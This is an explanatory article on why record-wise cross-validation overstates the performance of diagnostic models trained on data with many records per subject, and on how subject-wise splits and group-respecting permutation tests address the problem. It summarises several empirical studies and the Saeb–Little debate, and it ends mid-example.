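# Evaluating models on grouped data: why IID assumptions fail and how permutation tests should respect the grouping

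## What goes wrong when a dataset has many records from few subjects?

In grouped data, several measurements come from the same source. Such data are common in medicine and biology, where recruiting another patient or raising another animal usually costs far more than taking another measurement from one already in the study. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) uses a public Parkinson's dataset of 1,040 voice recordings from 40 people.

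A *record* is one measurement that goes into a model, such as a voice recording, an image or a spectrum. A *group* is the source that several records share. It is usually a subject, meaning a person or an animal, but it can also be a bacterial strain, a production batch or a hospital. Statisticians tend to call a group a "cluster", and *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), a paper on testing classifiers with biological data, calls it a "bucket".

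A diagnostic model can score very well on grouped data and then do poorly on people outside the dataset. Much of the problem comes from a common testing method that treats every record as if it came from a different person.

### Training, testing and the IID assumption

A classifier learns from a *training set* of records with known labels, such as "healthy" or "Parkinson's". Its score on those records means little, because a flexible enough model can memorise them. Researchers therefore set aside some labelled records as a *test set* and score the model on them.

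When a dataset is small, a single test set gives a noisy estimate of a model's performance, so many researchers use *cross-validation*. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into k parts of about equal size, called folds, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the remaining fold. The analyst repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, then averages the k scores to get the estimate. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation* (Wilimitis and Walsh, 2023) gives five or ten as the usual number of folds.

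Cross-validation normally assigns records to folds at random. This relies on the assumption that the records are *IID* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each data point is drawn independently from the same probability distribution (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*). Under this assumption, one record gives no information about the next, and a random test set behaves like a new sample from the population where the model will be used.

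Grouping violates the independence part of the IID assumption. Records drawn by picking a subject at random and then one of that subject's records all have the same distribution, but a second record from the same subject will resemble the first. In speech data, for example, both recordings come from the same vocal tract and probably the same phone.

In diagnostic datasets, a subject's records usually share a label too. *Beyond Perfect Scores* writes this as y_i = W_b(i), where b(i) is the bucket that holds record i and W_b(i) is that bucket's label. The 1,040 labels in the voice dataset are the labels of 40 people, each repeated 26 times.

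Groups can also sit inside larger groups, which statisticians call *nesting*. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of studies with several medical centres, where measurements belong to patients and patients belong to centres. All the images from one scanner have something in common, even when they come from different patients. Sikkel, Francis and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, studied calcium sparks (brief local releases of calcium) in rat heart muscle cells, where sparks are nested in cells and cells in rats. Two sparks from one cell may be more alike than two from different cells of the same rat.

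Grouped data can be split at random in two ways. A *record-wise split* assigns each record to the training or test set separately, so one person's records usually end up in both sets. A *subject-wise split* randomly assigns each person, with all of their records, to one set. In cross-validation, the folds likewise consist of either random records or whole subjects.

### Four walkers

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model has to tell from walking speed whether a person has Parkinson's disease, which tends to slow people down. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person always walks at the same speed and contributes ten records, which makes 40 in all.

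In the record-wise case, if the test record belongs to the fast healthy walker, the training data contain that person's nine other records, all at 1.0 metres per second and labelled "healthy". Nobody else in the dataset walks at that speed, so the model correctly predicts "healthy". It also classifies the slow healthy walker correctly, since neither patient walks at 0.4 metres per second. The model's accuracy across all records is 100%.

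In the subject-wise case, the training set contains none of the test person's ten records, so the model can learn at most a general tendency for patients to walk more slowly. A cut-off at about 0.5 metres per second correctly classifies the fast healthy person and the slow patient but misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient. Saeb and colleagues put the accuracy at roughly 50%, which is chance level.

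The exact figure depends on the classifier. One that copies the label of the closest speed in the training set scores 100% under the record-wise split. If we remove each test person's own records from the training set, it gets all four people wrong. The closest speed to 1.0 is a patient's 0.6, both neighbours of 0.4 are patients, and the closest speed to either patient's is the slow healthy walker's 0.4. Four people are too few for any accuracy to mean much, but the record-wise score would still be 100% if we assigned the four people's diagnoses at random.

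Chaibub Neto and colleagues named this effect *identity confounding*. It is the part of a model's measured performance that comes from recognising subjects instead of the condition to be predicted. The model can recognise subjects without names or patient numbers by using any stable trait, or any combination of traits that together identify a subject. Saeb and colleagues mention waist size and blood type, which are often in clinical records and change slowly or never.

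*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* trained classifiers to identify individual children, both autistic and typically developing, from their movement data. With a record-wise split, the classifiers were perfectly accurate. The data therefore contained identifying information that a diagnostic model could use. A further test is needed to show whether a diagnostic model did use it, and how much of its score came from it.

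### Why the score goes up

Hornung and colleagues explain the upward bias with an extreme case in which all of a subject's records are exact copies of each other. A record-wise split would put some copies in the training set and others in the test set, so the model would be tested on data it was trained on, which everyone agrees is wrong. Records that are similar but not identical cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

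Recognising subjects can inflate a model's test score slightly or enormously, depending on the data. It helps most when the label never changes within a subject, because a model that recognises the subject can then predict the label. It also helps when the features contain something stable about the person, and when there are few subjects, since four walking speeds are easier to tell apart than four thousand.

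Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds does not fix the problem. A hundred repetitions will probably give similar scores, but Baygin and colleagues warn that this agreement should not reassure the analyst, because the subject-specific signal is on both sides of every split. The repetitions give a steady estimate of how well the model handles further records from people in its training data. That is sometimes the right quantity, for instance when a device will go on monitoring the same patients, but it is the wrong one when the model will diagnose new people.

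### Why the score looks too certain

Splitting by subject, so that no test person appears in the training set, removes the bias from shared subjects. It does not fix the other problem, which is with the error bars.

Suppose a test set has 20 subjects with 100 voice recordings each. If the model has trouble with one person's voice, it will probably misread most of that person's recordings, and the hundredth mistake adds little information beyond the first few. The score therefore shouldn't be treated as an average over 2,000 independent trials. Biologists call the error of counting such records as separate evidence *pseudoreplication*.

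The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how alike the records of one subject are. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*, define it as a share of variance:

ρ = variance between subjects / (variance between subjects + variance within subjects)

Records from the same subject are no more alike than records from different subjects when ρ = 0, and they are identical when ρ = 1.

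The effect on an average follows from a short calculation. Take N records in total, m from each subject, each with variance σ². If all of them were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/N. With grouping, each record also has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 other records of its subject. Adding these up gives

variance of the mean = (σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing N by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent records needed to estimate the mean with the same precision.

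For 20 subjects with 100 records each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 2,000 records carry the information of about 40. If the model scored 80%, a naive 95% confidence interval from 2,000 records would be about 2 percentage points either side. The corrected interval is about seven times as wide, or 12 points either side. (The ρ that matters for this purpose is the correlation between the model's successes and failures on one subject's records. It can differ from the correlation between the raw measurements.)

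Extra records per subject soon add little. Ten records from each of the 20 subjects, a tenth of the data, would already give an effective sample size of 36. A thousand from each would give just under 40, because the effective size approaches the number of subjects divided by ρ as m grows. Using 40 subjects instead of 20, with ten records each, would give about 73.

Correcting for the grouping can make a significant result nonsignificant. Sikkel and colleagues compared 76 heart cells from 10 healthy rats with 79 cells from 10 rats with heart failure. For the time a calcium signal takes to reach half its peak, an ordinary t-test that treated all 155 cells as independent gave p = 0.018. Although the intraclass correlation was only 12%, an analysis that accounted for which rat each cell came from raised the standard error from 0.520 to 0.716 milliseconds and the p-value to 0.109. The standard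 error grew by a factor of 1.38, close to the 1.35 that the design effect predicts for roughly eight cells per rat. The difference in the size of the calcium signal remained significant, though its p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.010.

The 696 sparks were nested at two levels, since they came from 39 cells in 12 rats. On the ordinary test, their amplitude differed between sick and healthy rats at p < 0.001. Including one level of grouping in the model still gave p = 0.001, but including both cells and rats gave p = 0.239 and a standard error seven times the ordinary test's.

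The formula assumes groups of similar size and a single known ρ, but real data rarely meet either assumption. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people and ρ = 0.6, where the effective sample size is about 48. They still advise treating the number of people, 30, as the main reference, because ρ is seldom known precisely and may differ from person to person. This seems safer, especially since an estimate of ρ from a few subjects is unreliable.

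When groups differ in size, an analyst can also compute the standard error directly from the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does this for tests of language models, where several questions often share a passage of text or are otherwise related. The method starts with the square of the ordinary standard error. For every pair of answers in the same group, it then adds the product of their deviations from the average score, divided by the square of the number of questions. Answers that tend to be right or wrong together increase the total, while unrelated answers barely change it. When the groups are the same size and share a common ρ, the result reduces to the design effect.

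### The permutation test

Error bars show how far a score might move with another sample. Researchers with small datasets often also want to know whether a model could have reached its score if the labels were unrelated to the data. They can check this with a *permutation test*, which involves shuffling the labels many times and looking at the resulting scores. The test doesn't assume a normal distribution or require a large sample.

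The method is easiest to follow where each independent unit supplies one number. Holt and Sullivan (2023), in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, use an economics experiment with seven trading sessions. In three sessions the traders started with plenty of cash, and the average share prices were 3.43, 3.73 and 3.97 dollars. In the other four they started with plenty of shares, and the averages were 3.03, 3.32, 2.55 and 3.06. The mean price was 0.72 dollars higher in the cash-rich sessions. (Each session had nine traders and 15 rounds of trading. One average per session turns this heavily grouped dataset into seven independent values.)

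The *null hypothesis* is that the starting cash made no difference. If so, the seven prices would have been the same regardless, and any three sessions could just as well have been labeled "cash-rich". There are 35 ways to choose three sessions out of seven. The analyst computes the difference in means for each of them to get the *null distribution*, the spread of differences to expect if the starting cash had no effect.

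The *p-value* is the share of labellings that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Here only the real labelling gives a difference of 0.72 or more in favour of cash, so p = 1/35, or about 0.029. A two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, also counts the labelling that gives −0.73, so p = 2/35, or about 0.057. Three sessions against four allow only 35 labellings, so the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/35.

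For a classifier, the score takes the place of the difference in means. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, applied the idea to brain scans of 50 people with Alzheimer's-type dementia and 50 healthy people of matched age. They trained a classifier on the thickness of the cortex and estimated its accuracy by cross-validation. Then they repeated the training and testing with 10,000 random reassignments of the labels, since a hundred scans allow far too many to try them all. The p-value was the share of reassignments that gave an accuracy at least as high as the real labels did.

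The p-value depended heavily on the number of test scans. With 40 training scans, the classifier was right about 70% of the time whether each round tested it on 10, 20 or 40 scans, but the p-values were 0.17, 0.05 and 0.007 respectively. A classifier that has learned nothing is much more likely to get 7 out of 10 right by luck than 28 out of 40.

Each of those scans came from a different person. If the 40 test scans had instead been four near-identical scans from each of ten people, a test that shuffled them one by one would have reported a p-value of about 0.007 when the evidence supported only about 0.17. Shuffling is valid only if the shuffled items are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are swapped, because only then is every relabelling as likely under the null hypothesis as the one that occurred.

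## How much does splitting by record overstate performance?

The most direct way to measure the overstatement is to score the same kind of model on the same data twice, once with a record-wise split and once with a subject-wise split. Researchers have done this for voices, movement, brain recordings and several kinds of medical image. Record-wise accuracy is usually 4 to 30 percentage points higher, though in a few cases the two scores are almost the same.

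### The 2017 experiments

Saeb and colleagues, who devised the example of the four walkers, also made the comparison on real data. They used a public dataset in which 30 people carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up or down stairs. It has 10,299 records, about 343 per person, each covering 2.56 seconds. They classified the activity in each record with a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data.

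With a subject-wise split, the error was 27% when the data came from only two people. It fell to 9% with 30 people, and to about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds, where each model was trained on 29 people and tested on the remaining one. With a record-wise split, the error was about 2% even with two people, and adding people or folds made no significant difference. Training on more people therefore improved the model's performance on people it had not seen, but the record-wise error did not reflect this improvement.

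Everyone performed all six activities, so knowing whose recording it is doesn't reveal the activity, and recognising people can't be the whole explanation here. A model trained on a person's other records can also learn how that person sits and stands, which helps much less with anyone else. A record-wise split can therefore mislead even when the label varies within each subject.

To find out which properties of the data produce the gap, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients and healthy people. Leaving out the subscripts, each measured value was

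y = aβ + bu + cv + dε

Here β is 1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person. For each feature, the simulation draws u once per person and a new v for every record, while ε is the same for everyone. So a sets the effect of the disease, b sets how much people differ from each other, and c sets how much one person's records vary. The simulation used 0.5 for a and 0.1 for d, varied b and c between 0 and 2, and included 4 to 32 people, each with 100 records of ten features.

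For one record from a new person, u and v are both noise around the average for patients or healthy people, with total variance b² + c². Under a record-wise split, the training set contains other records from the same person with the same u, so a model can use u to recognize that person. When there were few people, raising b greatly increased the subject-wise error but left the record-wise error about the same.

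A simulation also allows a check that most real studies can't make. Saeb and colleagues generated ten more people from the same equation and tested the trained models on them. The subject-wise error was close to the error on these new people, while the record-wise error was far too low. The gap was widest with few subjects and narrowed as the number grew, but it was still there at 32. (Max Little and colleagues, in an accompanying review, argued that subject-wise scores can also be too pessimistic when people differ a lot.)

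### How often papers split by record

Saeb and colleagues then reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 (45%) had split by record. Among the 47 papers with usable accuracies, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise papers and 13.0% for subject-wise ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but it isn't a clean measure of inflation because the papers studied different conditions with different sensors. Other researchers cited the two sets of papers about equally often (a median of 9.0 citations against 10.5), which suggests that readers weren't discounting the record-wise results.

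The practice extends well beyond wearables. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers that had found *leakage* in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. Leakage is a misleading link between the data and the labels that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data, and it usually raises the test score. One of their eight types is dependence between training and test samples, and the extreme case is having the same patients in both. They make an exception when the claim is about data with the same dependence, which would cover a device that keeps monitoring the people it was trained on.

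Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Eleven of its 41 entries list non-independence as a problem, and eight of those, covering 108 papers, list no other problem. Not all of these involve shared subjects, since the category also includes cases such as related proteins on both sides of a split. The list includes only known failures, so it gives a minimum number of affected papers and can't be used to estimate what share of all papers have the problem.

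### Two measurements on Parkinson's voices

Splitting by record can overstate performance even when each person has only two records. Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi (2021), in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques on the Results*, used recordings from a smartphone study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease said "aaah" for ten seconds. They matched the two groups by age and gender and kept two recordings per person. A support vector machine, a classifier fitted to separate two classes by the widest margin, reached about 73.5% accuracy in record-wise cross-validation and 62–63% in subject-wise cross-validation.

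They had also set aside a third of the data before any cross-validation, from people who were not in the training data. The support vector machine did about 20 points worse on these people than the record-wise estimate and about 10 points worse than the subject-wise one. Both comparisons imply an accuracy only slightly above the 50% that guessing would give with matched groups. For a random forest, the record-wise estimate was more than 25 points too high and the subject-wise estimate about 3 points too high. Cross-validating by subject therefore removed most of the error for the random forest but only about half of it for the support vector machine.

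When Tougui and colleagues set aside a random third of the recordings instead, the held-out score was within about two points of the record-wise cross-validation score. A separate test set does not prevent overstated performance if the analyst creates it by splitting records.

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) compared the two splits on two older Parkinson's datasets, with the model type and tuning procedure fixed. The first dataset has 195 voice recordings from 24 patients and 8 healthy people. The main model was an *elastic net*, a linear model with a penalty that shrinks its weights and sets some to zero. The paper measured its performance by *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

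The AUC was 0.892 with record-wise folds and 0.693 with subject-wise folds, a difference of 0.200 (95% interval 0.087 to 0.330, from resampling whole people). The paper's abstract gives a smaller drop, to 0.780, but that comparison also changes the class weighting and the splitting method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of shared subjects. Averaging the AUCs of the separate folds gave a similar difference of 0.175 but a much wider interval, from −0.021 to 0.371. With only eight healthy people, a subject-wise test fold may contain just one or two of them, which makes its AUC very erratic.

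The second dataset has 5,875 home recordings from 42 people who all have Parkinson's, or about 140 each. The task was to predict a clinical score of how severe their symptoms were. The measure was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always predicting the mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model no better than a constant guess, and negative for a worse one. The elastic net had an R² of 0.105 with record-wise folds and −0.037 with subject-wise folds. Over five ways of dividing the patients, the pooled R² values were 0.106 and −0.065, and the interval for the difference ran from 0.138 to 0.225.

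The voice classifier's record-wise score was inflated, but some signal seems to remain, because 0.693 is still above chance. None of the severity model's record-wise performance carried over to unseen patients. Its predictions for them were off by 9.12 points on average, compared with 8.91 for always guessing the average of the training data. A random forest did even worse with subject-wise folds, with an R² of −0.483, so the linear model's simplicity doesn't explain its failure.

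Age had the largest influence on the severity model's predictions. Age differs between patients but is the same in all of one patient's recordings, so Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the model had mostly learned who each patient was. For a linear model, this need not mean identifying individual patients. A line relating age to severity can fit 42 patients partly by luck, and it will then fit their other recordings too, but it may be useless for a new patient.

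The voice signal that remains after splitting by subject is less certain than it looks. With 24 patients and 8 healthy controls, a rough calculation that counts each person once puts the standard error of the 0.69 AUC at about 0.10, so the AUC is just under two standard errors above chance. The random forest's score of 0.829 on the subject-wise folds in the abstract's comparison makes a real signal more likely, but eight controls are very few to base it on.

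### Slices of a scan

Medical scans can produce especially similar records. *Optical coherence tomography* uses light to build a three-dimensional image of tissue as a stack of thin slices, and neighbouring slices share structures and noise. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, trained one neural network on several public collections of these slices. On 3,231 retinal images from 45 people, who were healthy or had one of two eye diseases, its accuracy was 89.9% after a split by image and 60.3% after a split by person or scan.

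In their breast tissue data, accuracy in telling cancer from healthy tissue fell only from 97.8% to 93.5%, and the AUC from 1.000 to 0.996, even though that collection has far more slices per person (18,480 images, also from 45 people). Tampu and colleagues suggest that this task is easier. A network that is right about 93.5% of images from new people can gain at most 6.5 points from having seen those people before.

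A large number of patients didn't solve the problem in a third collection, which has retinal images from 5,319 people. In the earlier version of the collection, accuracy was 77.0% after splitting by image and 66.9% after splitting by patient. In a later version, it was 73.8% and 67.1%. The earlier version also came with a test set that overlapped the training data by 92%. Researchers who used it as supplied would have got 91.1% accuracy from this network.

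Brain scans show gaps of similar size. A scoping review, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (2025), describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which accuracy on one dataset was 94% after splitting by slice and 66% after splitting by subject. Only 2 of the 44 studies in the review met all three of its conditions for credible reporting.

Sometimes a dataset's users can't tell that its records share subjects. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (*Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, 2026) examined a popular collection of 7,200 brain tumour images that has no patient identifiers. Its curator had announced that the current version had no duplicates and no overlap between training and test images. Duong and colleagues matched the images to their original sources and found that 1,269 of the 1,600 test images had a copy in the training set, sometimes mirrored or rotated.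 Only 87 test images had neither a copy nor a known patient in the training set.

They then measured how much accuracy fell when each patient's data stayed on one side of the split. Most models lost between 3 and 8 points, but one network lost only 0.2. These figures probably understate the full effect of splitting at random, because the comparison split already kept together the duplicates they had detected earlier.

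### Blood cells, hops and gestures

Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, found a small gap between random and subject-wise splits when classifying 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people as leukaemic or normal. Albzour extracted features from the images with a pretrained network, without fine-tuning it on the cells, and trained two conventional classifiers on those features. Their AUCs were 0.920 and 0.916 with a random split and 0.880 and 0.878 with a subject-wise split, a drop of about 0.04 each. Albzour expects a larger drop for a network fine-tuned on the images, since it could also learn each patient's staining and texture, but did not test this.

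The same two types of classifier scored 0.744 and 0.781 on images from 28 new patients. That further fall of 0.10 to 0.14 is much larger than the gap between the two splits, and shared patients can't explain it. The new images may differ in some other way, or the fall may be partly due to chance, because 28 patients leave a lot of uncertainty. A subject-wise score can still overestimate performance on the next group of patients.

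The clearest evidence on how the type of model affects the overstatement comes from *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (2026). Its data are 623 sideways hops by 72 people who had had knee ligament surgery, with five to ten hops per person. The researchers trained ten classifiers to predict from the movement whether a person was afraid of another injury. They tested each classifier with record-wise ten-fold cross-validation, and again by leaving out one participant at a time.

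| Classifier | How it decides | Record-wise accuracy | Subject-wise accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | many trees | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| k-nearest neighbours | most similar records | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| XGBoost | many trees | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Random forest | many trees | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Gradient boosting | many trees | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| LightGBM | many trees | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
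| AdaBoost | many simple rules | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Quadratic discriminant | curved boundary | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Linear discriminant | straight boundary | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression | straight boundary | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

With the subject-wise split, all ten classifiers are within six points of each other. With the record-wise split they range over 21 points, and extra trees look far better than logistic regression when the two are almost equally good with new people. So a record-wise split can also lead a researcher to choose a model for the wrong reason. (The paper's text puts the gap for the two linear models at 0.03 or less, but its own table gives 0.06 and 0.07.)

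All of these scores may be a little high. The researchers chose ten movement features before the cross-validation, using a ranking they had computed on pooled data. They argue that this kept selection bias out of the comparison because every split used the same features. That makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking could have raised the scores in both columns if it used the labels of people who were later test subjects.

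In some cases nobody has reported the subject-wise score, so accuracy on new people is unknown. One example is a system that lets a drone recognise ten rescue gestures. Its developers, Liu and Szirányi, reported over 99% accuracy on data from six people, after a random split that put 90% of the data in the training set and 10% in the test set. In *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, Varga (2026) argues convincingly that the test set can't have consisted of new people, because 10% of six is not a whole number. Varga also asked three language models whether the learning curves showed signs of leakage. All three answered yes, but this adds little because the question suggested the answer.

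### What makes the gap large or small

The number of people matters, as the simulation showed, but the retinal images from thousands of patients still gave a gap of 7 to 10 points. The number of records per person matters mostly when it goes from one to two. If each person has m records and the analyst uses k folds, a test record has on average about

(m − 1) × (k − 1)/k

records from the same person in the training set. With ten folds, that is 0.9 for two recordings per person and about 7 for the hops. For the 140 recordings per patient in the severity data, with five folds, it is about 111. A single companion was enough to produce the 11-point gap that Tougui and colleagues found. Further companions make it more likely that one of them closely resembles the test record.

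How closely records from the same subject resemble each other depends on how strong that subject's individual signature is compared with the rest of the signal. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of work on EEG (scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity), describes these signatures as strong enough for a model to score well by memorising who each subject is.

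Models can also learn to recognise things other than people, such as a single trial within a recording. *CoupleFlow* (2026) studies models that use EEG to identify which of two speakers someone is listening to. Each recording consists of trials, which the researchers cut into short windows. Accuracy rose by at most 2.0 points when the training and test data shared stories but no trials, and by 16.7 to 31.5 points when they shared trials. Each trial has its own slow drifts, electrode contact and posture, and the listener attends to the same side throughout, so recognising the trial is enough to get the answer. In one dataset the EEG showed no time-locking to the audio, and the researchers conclude that the accuracy there can only have come from the split.

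Recognising the recording session helped much less in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026). The researchers trained models on individual people and compared folds that mixed sessions, runs or blocks with folds that held out a whole one. Mixing raised accuracy by an average of only 0.016 across six comparisons, with differences ranging from −0.019 to 0.040. A likely reason is that people imagine many different words in one session, so recognising the session doesn't identify the word. Accuracy was also low under both schemes, at 0.25 to 0.33.

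A more flexible model can use more of a signature. A nearest-neighbour classifier can treat each person as a separate case, while a linear model has to draw one boundary through the whole dataset. That would explain why the linear models had the smallest gaps in the hop study, and why a linear classifier lost the least among the models that Duong and colleagues trained on fixed image features.

But the linear model for Parkinson's voices lost 0.200 of AUC, so simplicity is no guarantee. What counts is flexibility relative to the number of people. If we represent each person by one point, a straight boundary in 22 dimensions can separate almost any assignment of two labels to 32 points, as long as the points have no special arrangement. The voice data have 22 features and 32 people. With ten features and 72 people, as in the hop study, a straight boundary can fit almost none of the possible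 assignments. (The elastic net's penalty and the overlap between voice features reduce this freedom in practice.)

Because all these factors act together, nobody can correct a published record-wise score by subtracting a standard amount. Datta and Miranda Soberanis recommend reading such scores as upper bounds. If the data are available, rerunning the test with whole subjects held out is better.

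### A trap when repeating the subject-wise split

Repeating cross-validation properly takes some care. With few subjects, the score depends on who ends up in which fold, so analysts often repeat the cross-validation with different folds and look at the spread of scores. Many use *GroupKFold*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn that keeps all of a subject's records in one fold. To get new folds, they commonly shuffle the rows of the dataset and call the function again.

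Shuffling the rows doesn't produce a new division of subjects with the default settings, because GroupKFold assigns subjects to folds according to how many records they have, and shuffling doesn't change those numbers. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the voice data ten times and got the same division every time. When they used ten different divisions, the subject-wise AUC had a standard deviation of 0.063. An analyst who averages ten shuffled runs has tested one division ten times, so the scores will seem more stable than they are.

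Even the default division is somewhat arbitrary. Many of the voice subjects have the same number of recordings, and the software can order these tied subjects differently on different computers. Depending on that order, the AUC on the voice data ranged from 0.76 to 0.81.

Version 1.6 of scikit-learn added an option to GroupKFold that shuffles subjects. It is off by default, and each repetition needs a different random seed because the same seed gives the same folds. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used a related function, StratifiedGroupKFold, which can also shuffle subjects and tries to keep the proportion of patients similar in every fold. They checked that the ten divisions were all different.

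## Is splitting by subject always the right remedy?

Saeb and colleagues advised researchers to split diagnostic data by subject. Max Little, a mathematician who reviewed their paper, thought this could make matters worse. The journal *GigaScience* published his objection, a second reviewer's view and the authors' reply as *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017).

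### Little's objection

Little proposed a different model of the data, in which each person has their own distribution of measurements. Each record is drawn from the distribution of a person picked at random for that record. Statisticians call this a *mixture model*. The records cluster by person, so a flexible classifier can learn to recognise people. But the records are still IID, because each is drawn independently from the same overall mixture.

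If the data are IID samples from a mixture of the subjects' distributions, a random split does no harm, since both parts are IID samples from that mixture. A subject-wise split puts some people's distributions in the training set and other people's in the test set, so the two sets have different distributions. Little concluded that the subject-wise split, rather than the random one, breaks the assumptions of cross-validation.

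He supported this with voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, from the study that produced the Parkinson's severity dataset. For the feature he plotted, every person's recordings differed significantly from everyone else's. The correlation between consecutive recordings from the same person averaged only 0.06, so he saw no sign of dependence within a person.

Little offered another explanation for the gap between the two scores. Removing a person from the training set may remove part of the pattern that links the features to the disease. The model then *underfits*, meaning it misses structure it could have learned, and the subject-wise score comes out too low.

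His last point was that researchers should fix the confound itself. Suppose all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients. A model can learn to detect age from the voice, and it will still score well on people who were not in its training data. Readers might then trust the result because the researchers had split by subject.

### Two different targets

In their reply, Saeb and colleagues pointed out that a record-wise split on a small dataset would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from nose length. They said they would bet against the stock of any start-up that relied on record-wise results. If researchers recruit people at random from the target population, a person the model hasn't seen can represent a future patient. Saeb and colleagues accepted that even a subject-wise score can be too high, because developers adjust their models after seeing the test results.

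The second reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, supplied the distinction that settles most of the argument. Let X be the measurements, Y the label and Z the person they come from. Varoquaux noted that the expected error of a model can be *marginal* with respect to Z, which means averaged over people in general, or *conditional* on Z, which means computed for particular people. Written out for a dataset of G people, with L as the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) and f̂ as the trained model, the two targets are

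error on new people = E_train E_Z E_(X,Y)|Z [ L(Y, f̂(X)) ]

error on known people = E_train (1/G) Σ_g E_(X,Y)|Z=g [ L(Y, f̂(X)) ]

In the first line, Z is a new person from the population. We average the loss over that person's records, then over people in the population, then over the training sets we might have had. In the second line, g runs only over the G people in the training set, and only their future records are new. A subject-wise split estimates the first quantity, while spreading each person's records across the training and test sets estimates the second.

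Statisticians who use *mixed models*, which give each group its own random offset, have long made the same distinction. *Model Selection in Linear Mixed Models* (2013) calls leaving out whole clusters a marginal criterion and leaving out single observations a conditional one. Software such as *NoLimits.jl* (2026) offers both kinds of cross-validation.

### What the mixture argument gets right

If Little's model is exactly right, a record-wise split correctly estimates the error on the next record from the mixture, but the mixture contains only the G people in the dataset. For the four walkers, the record-wise score of 100% accurately predicts performance on a forty-first record from one of the same four. It is no evidence of how the classifier would do on a fifth person. If that person walks at 0.7 metres per second, a classifier that copies the diagnosis from the record with the closest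 speed will predict "Parkinson's", whatever the true diagnosis.

Little's argument treats the list of people as fixed. For a diagnostic tool, the people are a sample. Once we count that sampling as part of the randomness, two records from one person are dependent because they share whatever is peculiar to that person. The correlation of 0.06 doesn't measure this dependence, because a correlation between successive recordings subtracts the person's own average, which is what the recordings have in common. If someone's voice were always unusually high, with random variation around that pitch, their recordings would show no serial correlation but would still be easy to pick out.

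Splitting by subject does create a mismatch between the people in the training and test sets, but that mismatch is a reason to split this way. If each person in the dataset differs from all the others pooled together, the next patient probably will too, so a score meant to estimate performance on new patients should reflect that difficulty.

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) showed in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* that cross-validation is unbiased whenever the held-out fold and the remaining data have the same joint distribution as the future data and the training data, even if the records are not independent. In a mixed model, a random split therefore gives an unbiased estimate for new records from the same clusters, but generally a biased one for new clusters. They criticise earlier papers for assuming that correlated data always rule out ordinary cross-validation, so Little was right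 on that point. But for new patients, the subject-wise split is the one that meets the condition, except that its training sets are slightly smaller than the full data set.

For squared error, they also derived the size of the bias. The amount to add to the cross-validated error is

w = (2/n) Σ Cov(ŷ_i, y_i) − 2 Cov(ŷ_new, y_new)

where ŷ_i is the prediction for record i when its fold is held out, and Cov is the covariance between prediction and truth, given the features. Nose length makes a convenient example. Suppose each person has a typical severity score, which varies between people with variance 1, and each recording adds noise with variance 1. Nose length is the only feature and has nothing to do with severity. With many recordings per person, a model predicts the average score of whoever has the closest nose length.

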